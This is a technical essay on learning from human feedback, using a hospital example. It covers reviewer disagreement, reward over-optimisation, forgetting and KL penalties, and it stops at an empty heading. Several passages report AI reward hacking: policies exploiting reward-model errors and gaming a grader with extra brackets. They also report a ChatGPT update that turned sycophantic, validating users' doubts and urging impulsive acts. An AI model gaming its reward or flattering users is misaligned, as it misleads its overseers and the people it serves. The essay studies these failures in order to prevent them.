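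Many studies still split their data by item. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings of doctor–patient communication in which 87% of annotators appear in both the training and test sets. *ResponseRank* (2025) splits MultiPref at random, although it could be split by person. None of these recent studies tests whether a reward model trained on one group of domain experts satisfies another group.

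### What the remedies cost

If several physicians judge the same patients, the hospital can separate B's habits from the needs of B's patients, but it learns about fewer patients. Suppose the hospital can collect 1,000 labels. If all five physicians judge the same 50 patients, that uses 250 labels. The other 750 labels go to one patient each, so the data cover 800 patients instead of 1,000. Overlap can also make labels more accurate. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), single labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the most common answer among three labellers agreed 77% of the time but required three times as many labels.

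Capping each reviewer's total weight takes less work because it needs no new labels. If the hospital limits B to 30% of the total weight, each of B's labels counts 0.29 times as much as a colleague's. The effective number of reviewers rises from 2.5 to 4.7, and the pooled preference for admission falls from 60% to 45%. However, the 100 labels now carry about as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. If B was the only physician who judged patients with kidney disease, the cap also gives those patients' cases less weight. Any cap above 40% would still leave admission ahead.

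Removing unusual reviewers altogether is riskier. In the summarisation study, excluding workers with lower agreement rates didn't improve the reward model, and filtering the data generally made it less accurate.

Leave-one-reviewer-out retraining measures how much the model depends on each reviewer. The hospital retrains the model without each physician in turn and checks which recommendations change. Without B, the chest-pain labels favour observation by 28 to 12, while removing anyone else leaves admission ahead by 57 to 33. Removing B also removes 60% of these labels, which may itself change the recommendation, so the hospital should compare the result with a run that drops 60 labels at random. The method needs an extra training run for every reviewer, which is manageable for five physicians but would take a lot of compute for MultiPref's 227 annotators. If two physicians share a habit,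 removing either one may change little, because the other's labels still support it.

### Shrinking each reviewer's estimated habit

Partial pooling keeps everyone's labels and estimates how far each reviewer departs from the group. One way to do this is to add an offset bⱼ for each reviewer to the Bradley–Terry model. Write Δ for the score of admission minus the score of observation. The chance that reviewer j prefers admission is then

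σ(Δ + bⱼ)

A physician who admits patients readily has a positive offset. The developers fit the scores and offsets together, penalizing large offsets, and then train the policy on the scores alone. The policy therefore follows the group's typical judgement rather than the judgement of whoever supplied the most labels.

The penalty shrinks each offset towards zero, and it does so more strongly when there is little data. For a simple admission rate, the estimate is

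estimated offset = observed offset × n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of labels from the reviewer, and k is the variance of a single label divided by the variance between reviewers. If the group prefers admission 40% of the time, a yes-or-no label has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The variance between physicians is 0.094², or about 0.0088, so k is about 27. The table compares two reviewers who judged similar patients and preferred admission equally often.

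| | Reviewer with 5 labels | Reviewer with 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred admission | 3 of 5 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Observed offset | +20 points | +20 points |
| Fraction kept, n/(n + 27) | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Estimated offset | +3 points | +19 points |

Three admissions out of five could easily be chance, so the model estimates that the first reviewer is nearly typical. It estimates that the second admits more readily, and attributes most of the excess admissions to that reviewer instead of to the patients.

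Neural networks can do something similar. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, describes CrowdLayer, which adds a layer for each annotator to a shared network and learns that person's reliability and bias. Cai, Li and colleagues start every user's reward weights from the same learned values, then adjust them using that user's comparisons. They warn that training a separate model for each user overfits when each user has made only a few comparisons.

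Partial pooling has drawbacks. A new physician who is unusual will look ordinary until more labels arrive. With only five physicians, the variance between them is hard to estimate, so k may be far off. The method also can't separate physicians' habits from differences between their patients when the assignments don't overlap. If B judged all the patients with kidney disease and no others, the penalty on offsets makes the model attribute B's habit to the disease.

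A single offset per physician also misses pattern noise, since physician D's opposite tendencies with young women and older men could cancel out. The hospital could estimate a separate offset for each physician with each type of patient, but it would have fewer labels for each offset and would have to shrink the estimates more.

### Tracing behaviour back to labels

Influence functions estimate how much a model's error on a small set of trusted cases would change if one training label counted slightly more. The influence of label i is

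−∇L_val · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

The last term, ∇ℓᵢ, describes how the label pushes on the model's parameters. H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain those parameters, and ∇L_val converts the resulting shift into a change in error on the trusted cases. A positive influence means the label makes the model worse on those cases.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, first tested the method on errors they had planted. They took 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers and changed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers. Their trusted set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was also concise. A planted error received a higher influence score than an unaltered label 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods. For planted labels that favoured flattery, it was 71%.

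They then applied the method to the original labels and asked people to check the 100 that appeared most harmful and 100 chosen at random.

| Labels checked | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most harmful influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

A flagged label was 3.6 times as likely to be wrong as a random one, so the method is useful for deciding which labels to check first. But deleting all the flagged labels would have removed 38 correct labels along with the 47 wrong ones.

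The results depend on the trusted set. As few as 50 cases were enough to find planted errors, but accuracy fell to 62% when those cases came from a different dataset. If the hospital used B's judgements as its trusted set, the other physicians' labels would look harmful.

Min and colleagues scored individual labels, but the hospital could add up each physician's scores to approximate leave-one-reviewer-out retraining with far less computation. For 100,000 labels, preparing the data took 11.1 hours and calculating the scores took about a minute and a half. But the approximation assumes small changes, so it would be least reliable for B, whose removal takes away most of the data.

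### Modelling each reviewer's rules

Influence scores can show that B's labels affect the model without showing what rule B follows. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) introduces annotator policy models to make such rules visible. A language model first lists concepts relevant to the task, such as "ammunition", and software marks which of them appear in each text. The method then fits a simple model to each annotator's labels, either a weighted checklist or a set of rules such as "unsafe if X and Y are both present". All the annotators' models use the same concepts, so developers can list the rules that one person follows and another doesn't.

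To test whether the method could recover a known difference, the researchers created two synthetic annotators by giving GPT-4o extra instructions. "Alice" treated content about weapons as safe, and "Bob" treated content about drugs as safe. The concepts that appeared only in Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those that appeared only in Bob's all concerned weapons, which is correct. The test was easy, though, because each annotator ignored a whole topic.

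The method captured ordinary differences less completely. With five language models as annotators, the checklists predicted 73% to 82% of labels on new texts from the same dataset. For one annotator, the rules caught only 47% of the texts it had marked unsafe, so a readable model can miss about half of what a reviewer objects to.

Oesterling and colleagues also studied real people, using 350 chatbot conversations that 123 raters had each judged for safety. They compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the researchers say the objection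 to changing the subject "has merit", because the instructions didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough. Raters who misunderstood the task need clearer instructions, but resolving the other disagreements requires a decision about the safety policy.

This kind of model could reveal D's habit with young women if age and sex are among its concepts. The hospital would have to change the design, because Oesterling and colleagues let concepts count only towards "unsafe", but a patient's features can count for or against admission. Even then, the rules would show what D does differently but not why.

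### When the unusual reviewer is right

These methods detect reviewers who depart from a group or from a trusted set of answers, but such a reviewer may be the only one who is right. Partial pooling would treat that reviewer's correct judgements as a personal habit, and a method with signed trust values might even reverse them. A reviewer-disjoint test can also mislead, because a model that learned the right answer from D would score badly against four physicians who share a mistake. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for language models that act as judges, acknowledges that shared errors limit every test that relies on human annotations.

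This is a good reason not to delete or down-weight unusual labels automatically. It's a weaker reason to skip the audits, because the hospital should know when a recommendation depends on one physician, even if that physician is right. An audit can identify the patients the reviewers disagree about, and the hospital can then look for evidence from outside that group of reviewers.

Suppose D disagrees with the other four physicians on 40 patients. The hospital could ask outside specialists, ideally with different training and protocols, to review the full records without seeing who gave which answer. If they side with D on 30 of the 40, chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to D about once in a thousand times. D's labels should count for more with patients like these, and D's colleagues may need to learn what D has noticed. If the specialists side with the majority on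 30, the hospital has better grounds for giving D's labels less weight on such patients. If they split evenly, D and the others may simply hold different standards.

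## Why does a policy drift as feedback accumulates?

Suppose the hospital has decided whose labels to trust and now updates its policy every month. After a year, the policy may still have drifted, meaning that one or more updates have changed its behaviour in ways nobody intended. Drift has three main causes, each with different signs. If the policy has learned to exploit errors in the reward model, its scores from that model keep rising while physicians like its new recommendations less. If training on reviewed cases has overwritten other behaviour, recommendations get worse for patients nobody gave feedback about. If the physicians' standards have changed, they no longer agree with their earlier labels.

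### Scores that rise while quality falls

Every reward model makes errors. Training favours options with high scores, so it tends to select those whose errors raise their scores. Suppose the hospital's system also drafts discharge instructions, writing 100 drafts for each patient and keeping the one with the highest score. If true quality and the reward model's errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the winning draft will score about 3.5 points higher than a typical one, but only half of that gain will reflect better quality.

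Random error of this kind makes gains smaller than they look, but it doesn't make quality fall. Quality falls when the policy produces outputs outside the range that reviewers judged. If physicians preferred instructions with five warning signs to instructions with two, the reward model may give a higher score for every sign added, and the policy may end up listing forty. Raising a learned score past the point where real quality stops improving is called reward over-optimisation.

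Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, trained policies against the smaller models, and tracked what the gold model thought of the results. Its score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score after reinforcement learning followed

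d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4, and by 55 the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could move further before quality fell.

Later work has confirmed this shape in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. These methods train no separate reward model, so removing it doesn't avoid the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

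Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million therefore only doubles the KL divergence worth spending, and raises the best achievable gain by about 41%. The rule fitted well in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, even when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. (For the smallest reward model, growth with log M fitted about as well as growth with its square root, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.)

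That result offers the hospital only limited reassurance, because the noise was independent from label to label and fell mostly on close comparisons. It therefore tended to average out, whereas a bias that physicians share would not. Both studies also treat a model's labels as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real people sometimes choose an option that only appears to match what they want, and that their experiments omit this further source of over-optimisation.

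Later work casts doubt on their tentative finding that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimisation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used these judges to train story-writing policies. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before choosing were more accurate on a fixed test set at every model size, but judges that answered directly produced policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge's policy rose to a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while a policy trained with an untrained judge was rated 542 at the same point.

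Another language model supplied those ratings. Because it also answers directly, it may favour policies trained by judges like itself, and a limited follow-up with a different rater was inconclusive. Even so, the hospital shouldn't assume that a reward model that predicts held-out physician labels well will remain reliable once the policy starts optimising against it.

Fresh feedback helps because reviewers can then judge the outputs that the reward model got wrong. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total movement into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would raise the final score by b × d × log k. The second round would add 0.69 × b × d, and the fourth only 0.29 × b × d. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a small language model and a simulated labeller. Over-optimisation shrank but didn't disappear,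 and for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds.

Training each new reward model on all the preference data collected so far helped most. Restarting every round from the original policy was robust, while policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The hospital's monthly updates would probably continue from the last release, since restarting discards trained behaviour each time.

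### Learning one task and losing another

Training a policy on reviewed cases can change its behaviour on other cases, even if the reward model is accurate. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting, and how much the policy forgets depends partly on where the training examples come from.

For the chest-pain patients in the running example, the policy recommends admission with probability 0.2, observation with 0.5 and discharge with 0.3. Suppose the physicians decide that these patients should never be discharged but that either of the other options is fine. The policy could learn this by reinforcing its own acceptable recommendations. It would then recommend admission with probability 0.29 and observation with 0.71, a KL divergence of 0.36 from the old policy. If it instead copied physician B, who admits all of these patients, it would recommend admission with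 probability 1, a divergence of 1.61. Both policies obey the new rule, but copying B produces more than four times the divergence.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that this extra distance is associated with forgetting. They trained a language model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot policy to pick up a can in simulation, then tested both on unrelated skills they already had. Reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own outputs, improved performance on the new task with little loss elsewhere. Imitating supplied answers reached similar scores only with a larger loss of old skills.

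The KL divergence of the old policy from the new one, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 71% of the variation among language models and 96% in a small image classifier. The usual penalty uses the divergence in the opposite direction. If the relationship holds generally, the hospital could estimate forgetting from reviewed patients alone.

The image classifier also allowed a direct test of the explanation. Its task was to label a handwritten digit as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many sets of labels were equally right. Shenfeld and colleagues found the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs. Imitating those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The damage therefore depends on how far the supplied answers are from what the policy would have produced, not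 on imitation itself.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage for a model's own outputs. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. The loss is the average fall in accuracy on tasks outside the training data, so a negative loss is an improvement.

| New task | Imitation: gain | Imitation: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
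|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

But KL divergence was a much weaker predictor here. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. Pooling different tasks may partly explain this, since imitation produced divergences of around 800 to 1,250 on the arithmetic puzzles and below 50 on general knowledge, with similar losses. Pooling can't explain reversals within a single task, though. When a small Qwen model learned general knowledge by copying a larger model's answers, its divergence was 9.2 and it lost 11.9 points elsewhere. When it copied answers it had generated itself before training, its divergence was only 3.0, but it lost 14.0 points.

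*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also reports mixed results. Larger divergence was correlated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on a set of biomedical questions, although each correlation came from only six runs. A large KL divergence on reviewed patients is a good reason to look for damage elsewhere, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

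The Qwen result also shows that a model's own outputs have to be recent to protect against forgetting. Answers generated once, before training, didn't protect against it, but generating new ones at the start of each pass through the data largely did.

Training on fresh outputs doesn't fully protect a policy from forgetting. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that a problem the policy always gets right provides no training signal for reinforcement learning. Training then concentrates on other problems, and nothing maintains the skill. To isolate this effect, they saved the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and trained new models to imitate them, either in the original order or shuffled. On programming problems, a Llama model trained in the original order gained an average of 41.8 points between the start of training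 and its best score on each problem, but had lost 12.4 of those points by the end. With shuffled answers, it gained 37.5 and lost 4.3. Average accuracy rose in both cases, so the average alone would have hidden the losses.

Mixing in earlier successes reduced the losses in all six combinations of model and task, but final accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.6 points in three of them. The hospital's override log has a similar gap. Once the policy handles chest pain well, physicians stop overriding it, so chest pain disappears from the corrections and later updates on abdominal pain can undo what the policy learned about chest pain.

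### The cost of copying corrections

A correction is an action the policy didn't take and often was unlikely to take, so copying corrections is the kind of training most likely to cause forgetting. DAgger collects corrections in situations the policy reaches, but the actions still come from the expert. Turning each correction into a preference pair may not help either. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method that learned from good and bad answers written by other models, and it caused roughly as much forgetting as plain imitation.

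The damage also depends on the teacher. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model imitated demonstrations from a larger Qwen model. The Qwen learner forgot much less than the Gemma learner, and on one outside benchmark it even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. A physician's written advice is probably further from a language model's usual output than one Qwen model's text is from another's.

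The hospital could instead let the policy produce several recommendations, ask a physician to mark the acceptable ones, and train on those. This only works if the policy sometimes produces an acceptable recommendation. If it gives the right treatment a probability of 1 in 1,000, a physician would have to read about 1,000 recommendations to see it once, but could supply it immediately by correcting the policy.

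When copying is necessary, the training data should also include cases that the policy already handled well. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new one. In this model, imitating only the new behaviour eventually removes the old one completely, even though the model could represent both. If a fifth of the data shows the old behaviour, that behaviour keeps a fifth of the weight. Recommendations that physicians accepted are an easy source of such data.

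In the reinforcement learning experiments on forgetting, a program could check whether an answer was correct. A hospital would usually have to use a reward model instead, so avoiding imitation would reduce forgetting but increase the risk of over-optimisation.

### Reviewers who respond to the policy

Reviewers' labels can also change meaning as the policy improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares, but the dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the group. In the third, every group saw the same "alright" route, which was safe but too long. Participants scored each step from −50 to 50.

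People praised the first step of that third round when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. The step received an average of +9.8 from people who had watched a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had watched an alright one and −10.8 from those who had watched a good one, though the last two groups didn't differ reliably.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the policy currently does. Suppose that, for a high-risk patient, discharge is worth 0, observation 6 and admission 10. While the policy discharges such patients, a recommendation to observe is rated +6. Once the policy has learned to admit them, the same recommendation is rated −4. A reward model that treats both ratings as fixed scores would average them to about +1, which matches neither rating.

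The same misreading can make a learner lose behaviour that its trainer has just praised. MacGlashan and colleagues taught a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many quick rewards, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. The robot then drove forward, because that one small reward had lowered its estimate of the value of staying. They built this scenario to expose the flaw, which their own method, COACH, avoids by treating any positive feedback as a reason to repeat the behaviour.

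Direct comparisons are less affected than ratings by which policy the physician has been watching. Admission still ranks above observation, and observation above discharge, when the policy changes. This is a good reason to collect preference pairs instead of ratings when feedback covers several versions of a policy.

Where only ratings are available, developers can convert them into comparisons. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used ratings from 50 people without specialist training, who each watched agents learn three games for five or ten minutes per game. Nearly identical behaviour often received very different ratings at different times. Ji and Chen explain that people reward exploration early on and later expect results, though lapses of attention could also cause some of the inconsistency.

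Pref-GUIDE assumes that a person's standards hold steady for about five seconds. It compares every pair among ten consecutive ratings from that period, which gives 45 comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, it records no preference. A reward model fitted to these comparisons then keeps training the agent after the person has left.

With feedback from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, this method worked better in all three games than a model that predicted the raw ratings. Removing either the time window or the no-preference band made the results worse. With feedback from all 50 people, the method did slightly worse than the raw-rating model in one game. A version that combined the votes of everyone's reward models did best overall, and it beat expert-designed rewards in the two games that had such rewards.

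The hospital could apply the idea by comparing only ratings from the same month, or of the same version of the policy. Physicians see few similar patients in a month, so this would leave much less data. It also wouldn't settle which standard the policy should follow. If the department adopts a better chest-pain guideline in June, the comparisons from May remain consistent with one another, but training on them would teach the policy the old practice.

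### How a flattering update got through review

The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic shows how a new feedback signal can cause drift that a review misses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated GPT-4o also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. It believes the update's changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings, together weakened the influence of the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

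OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores −1 on the primary signal and +2 on user ratings. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is −0.7, and training discourages the answer. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the total rises to +0.2 and training encourages the answer, even though the primary signal is as accurate as before.

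Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had trained on, so a good result was weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. No pre-launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable, and began a full rollback on Monday. OpenAI has since called the launch the wrong decision and promised to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics look good.

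The ratings came from ordinary users, and physicians may be harder to flatter. But a hospital could easily repeat the mistake by adding physicians' clicks on "accept" to the reward. The policy could then raise its acceptance rate by recommending whatever the physician already seemed to favour in the notes, without helping patients. If the hospital also judged updates by their acceptance rate, such a change would look like a success. The only warning might be a senior physician's remark that the system had become too agreeable, and the hospital would need a rule that let it delay a release because of such a remark.

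## How well do penalties on change prevent drift?

The usual way to prevent drift is a KL penalty. For a simple decision like the one about chest pain, we can use algebra to calculate exactly how much change a given β allows.

### The best policy under a penalty

For one type of patient, write π(a) for the new policy's probability of action a, π_ref(a) for the reference policy's probability and r(a) for the action's score. The developers want to maximise

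Σ π(a)·r(a) − β Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

with probabilities that add up to 1. Zhao enforces that condition with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. At the maximum, every action satisfies

r(a) − β·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β − λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every action, this rearranges to

π(a) = π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best new policy is therefore proportional to the reference policy times exp(reward/β).

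If admission again scores 1 and the other two options score 0, the odds of admission rise by a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and 54.6 for β = 0.25.

| Policy | Admission | Observation | Discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Best policy at β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Best policy at β = 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

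Because the formula multiplies the old probabilities, it tends to preserve the old policy's mistakes as well as its sound behaviour. An action with zero probability stays at zero. If the right treatment has a probability of 0.001 and scores 1 point above the rest, an update at β = 1 raises its probability only to 0.0027. The penalty therefore limits how much physicians' feedback can correct a confidently wrong policy. It can also make training unstable. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, a 2022 paper, found that the penalty and its gradients exploded as a reference policy learned from demonstrations became overconfident.

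The penalty also prevents training from removing a dangerous action completely. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that the best policy still gives some probability to any bad output that the reference could produce. At β = 1, the probability of a recommendation that scores 2 points below the others falls from 0.01 to about 0.0014.

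### When the reference moves

The hospital updates its policy every month and uses the latest release as the new reference. If the scores stay the same and each update reaches its best policy, the second update multiplies the first result by exp(r/β) again. After k updates the policy is proportional to

π_ref(a)·exp(k·r(a)/β)

which is the result of a single update at β/k. At β = 1, the probability of admission goes from 0.20 to 0.40, 0.65, 0.83 and then 0.93, so four modest updates end up where one update at β = 0.25 would. None of the four has a KL divergence above 0.13 from the policy before it, but the last policy has a divergence of 1.27 from the original. After a year, the policy would recommend something other than admission about once in 40,000 patients. A penalty with a moving reference limits the speed of drift and leaves its total size open. A reference that follows the policy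 gradually, like the moving average in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), doesn't fix this, because it eventually catches up.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derived the same equivalence but found that resetting the reference worked better than the equivalence predicts. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model in place of human labellers and to grade the results. Summaries from a 1-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference and 78.1% with resets. Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 percentage points in three of the four models and made almost no difference in the other.

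They also compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, which should match after about five rounds. Scores from the reward model used in training were similar, but the grader's scores were clearly higher with resets. Lowering β step by step against a fixed reference also helped, but less.

The equivalence only describes where training should end up, and Ackermann and colleagues think how it gets there matters too. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient (the direction and steepness of the fastest improvement) was large. If training continued after the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current outputs. The next round then started from a policy whose outputs the reward model could score accurately.

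This gives the hospital a reason to finish each update properly, but Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that unlimited resets aren't safe.

One compromise is to use two references. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, trained image generators with a moving reference and added a second penalty for divergence from the original model. They made the second penalty weaker early in training to speed up learning and stronger later to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. Software scored the images, so the experiments involved no expert feedback.

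A second penalty helps by limiting how far repeated updates can move the policy from the original. If the hospital uses β = 1 for the penalty against the latest policy and β = 0.5 for the penalty against the original, the probability of admission approaches 0.65 over repeated updates but never exceeds it, as long as the scores stay the same. A single update at β = 0.5 against the original alone would also give 0.65.

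### Penalising steep rewards

Ackermann and colleagues also propose dropping the KL penalty and training the policy to maximise

expected reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the second term. This favours policies whose reward barely changes when their parameters change slightly. The argument is that real quality usually changes smoothly between similar answers. If one answer scores far above a nearly identical one, the reward model has probably made an error there, and a policy sitting on such a peak is probably exploiting it.

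The researchers estimate the effect of the new term by moving the parameters slightly along the gradient, recalculating the gradient and comparing the two gradients. In one experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

The table shows how often the trained models' answers to general instructions beat reference answers. The columns give the number of parameters.

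| Regularisation | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the training preferences and also judged the answers, so these figures measure how well the policies matched one language model's preferences. A test on school maths is more convincing because it had an answer key. A small language model graded the answers during training, and the policies could learn to exploit its grading by adding extra brackets and tags. The smaller policy's true accuracy was 24.2% with a KL penalty and 41.0% with gradient regularisation, while the larger policy's was 55.5% and 67.8% respectively. The researchers didn't tune the strength of either method for the maths tests, so a better β might have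 narrowed the gap.

The method assumes that wrong rewards form sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour a reward that is flat but wrong. A bias that many physicians share, such as the reluctance to start the heart-failure drug, could easily produce such a reward because it affects many similar cases in the same way. Medical quality can also change sharply after a small edit, since deleting "not" from a discharge instruction can reverse its meaning.

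### Too weak or too strong

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a KL penalty could stop a policy from getting worse. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on maths problems until its accuracy on a separate test was about to fall. They then continued training from that best version, using it as the penalty's reference and trying different values of the penalty's weight, β. At 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At 1.0, it prevented the decline, but the model stopped improving.

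A program checked the answers, so mistaken labels can't have caused the decline. The model was learning behaviors that worked on the training problems but failed on new ones. Noisy expert labels would be a second cause of decline.

The penalty falls short partly because of the direction in which it measures divergence. KL(new ‖ reference) averages over what the new policy does, so it is large when the new policy does things the reference rarely did, but it is much less sensitive to what the new policy has stopped doing. Suppose the reference uses two sound approaches equally often and the new policy uses one of them 99.9% of the time. KL(new ‖ reference) is then only 0.69, which adds a penalty of 0.07 at β = 0.1, while KL(reference ‖ new) is 2.76. In the ARMOR experiments, raising β reduced KL(new ‖ reference) sharply but KL(reference ‖ new) much less. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level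 Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove.

ARMOR replaces the penalty with examples. For each training problem, it adds one correct answer from the reference policy to the new policy's own attempts. It also optimises a mixture of the two policies, which lets the new one move further where the reference supports the change. Adding ARMOR to a standard training method raised average maths scores from 40.6 to 45.8 for one model and from 45.6 to 54.3 for another, and scores on two general tests also rose. With a second training method, maths scores rose by only 1.7 points and both general scores fell slightly.

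Using the reference answers alone prevented the decline but led to a lower peak. The mixture alone raised the peak, but the decline still occurred. The hospital could imitate the reference answers by training on old recommendations that were right. Without an answer key, it would need later outcomes or careful review to identify them.

### Large changes in rare cases

Developers usually average the KL divergence over all cases, as in the limit that *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. The average can hide a dangerous change. Suppose 1 in 1,000 patients has a torn aorta, and an update raises the policy's probability of discharging them from 0.01 to 0.90. For these patients the KL divergence is

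0.90·log(0.90/0.01) + 0.10·log(0.10/0.99) ≈ 3.82

If nothing changes for anyone else, the average divergence is 0.0038, so a hospital that allowed an average of 0.01 would approve this update. Among 100,000 patients, 100 would have a torn aorta, and the expected number of these the policy recommends discharging would rise from 1 to 90.

The penalty offers some protection if the policy can treat these patients separately. At β = 1, the reward model would have to score discharge 6.8 points too high to justify the change, but at β = 0.1 an error of 0.68 would be enough. The protection is weaker when the policy uses the same parameters for all patients. An update that helps the other 999 patients may also change this recommendation, and the penalty for that change is tiny. The hospital should therefore measure divergence separately for dangerous conditions and look at the largest changes as well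 as the average.

Extreme reward errors are a related danger. Suppose a strange output has a reference probability of one in a million and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000. Raising its probability to 1% adds 10 to the expected reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors aren't rare enough, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the original. If large errors are sufficiently rare, weakening the penalty improves real quality. The reward models they measured seemed to meet this condition. A hospital can also cap its scores, which rules out errors of unlimited size.

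### When the software applies a different penalty

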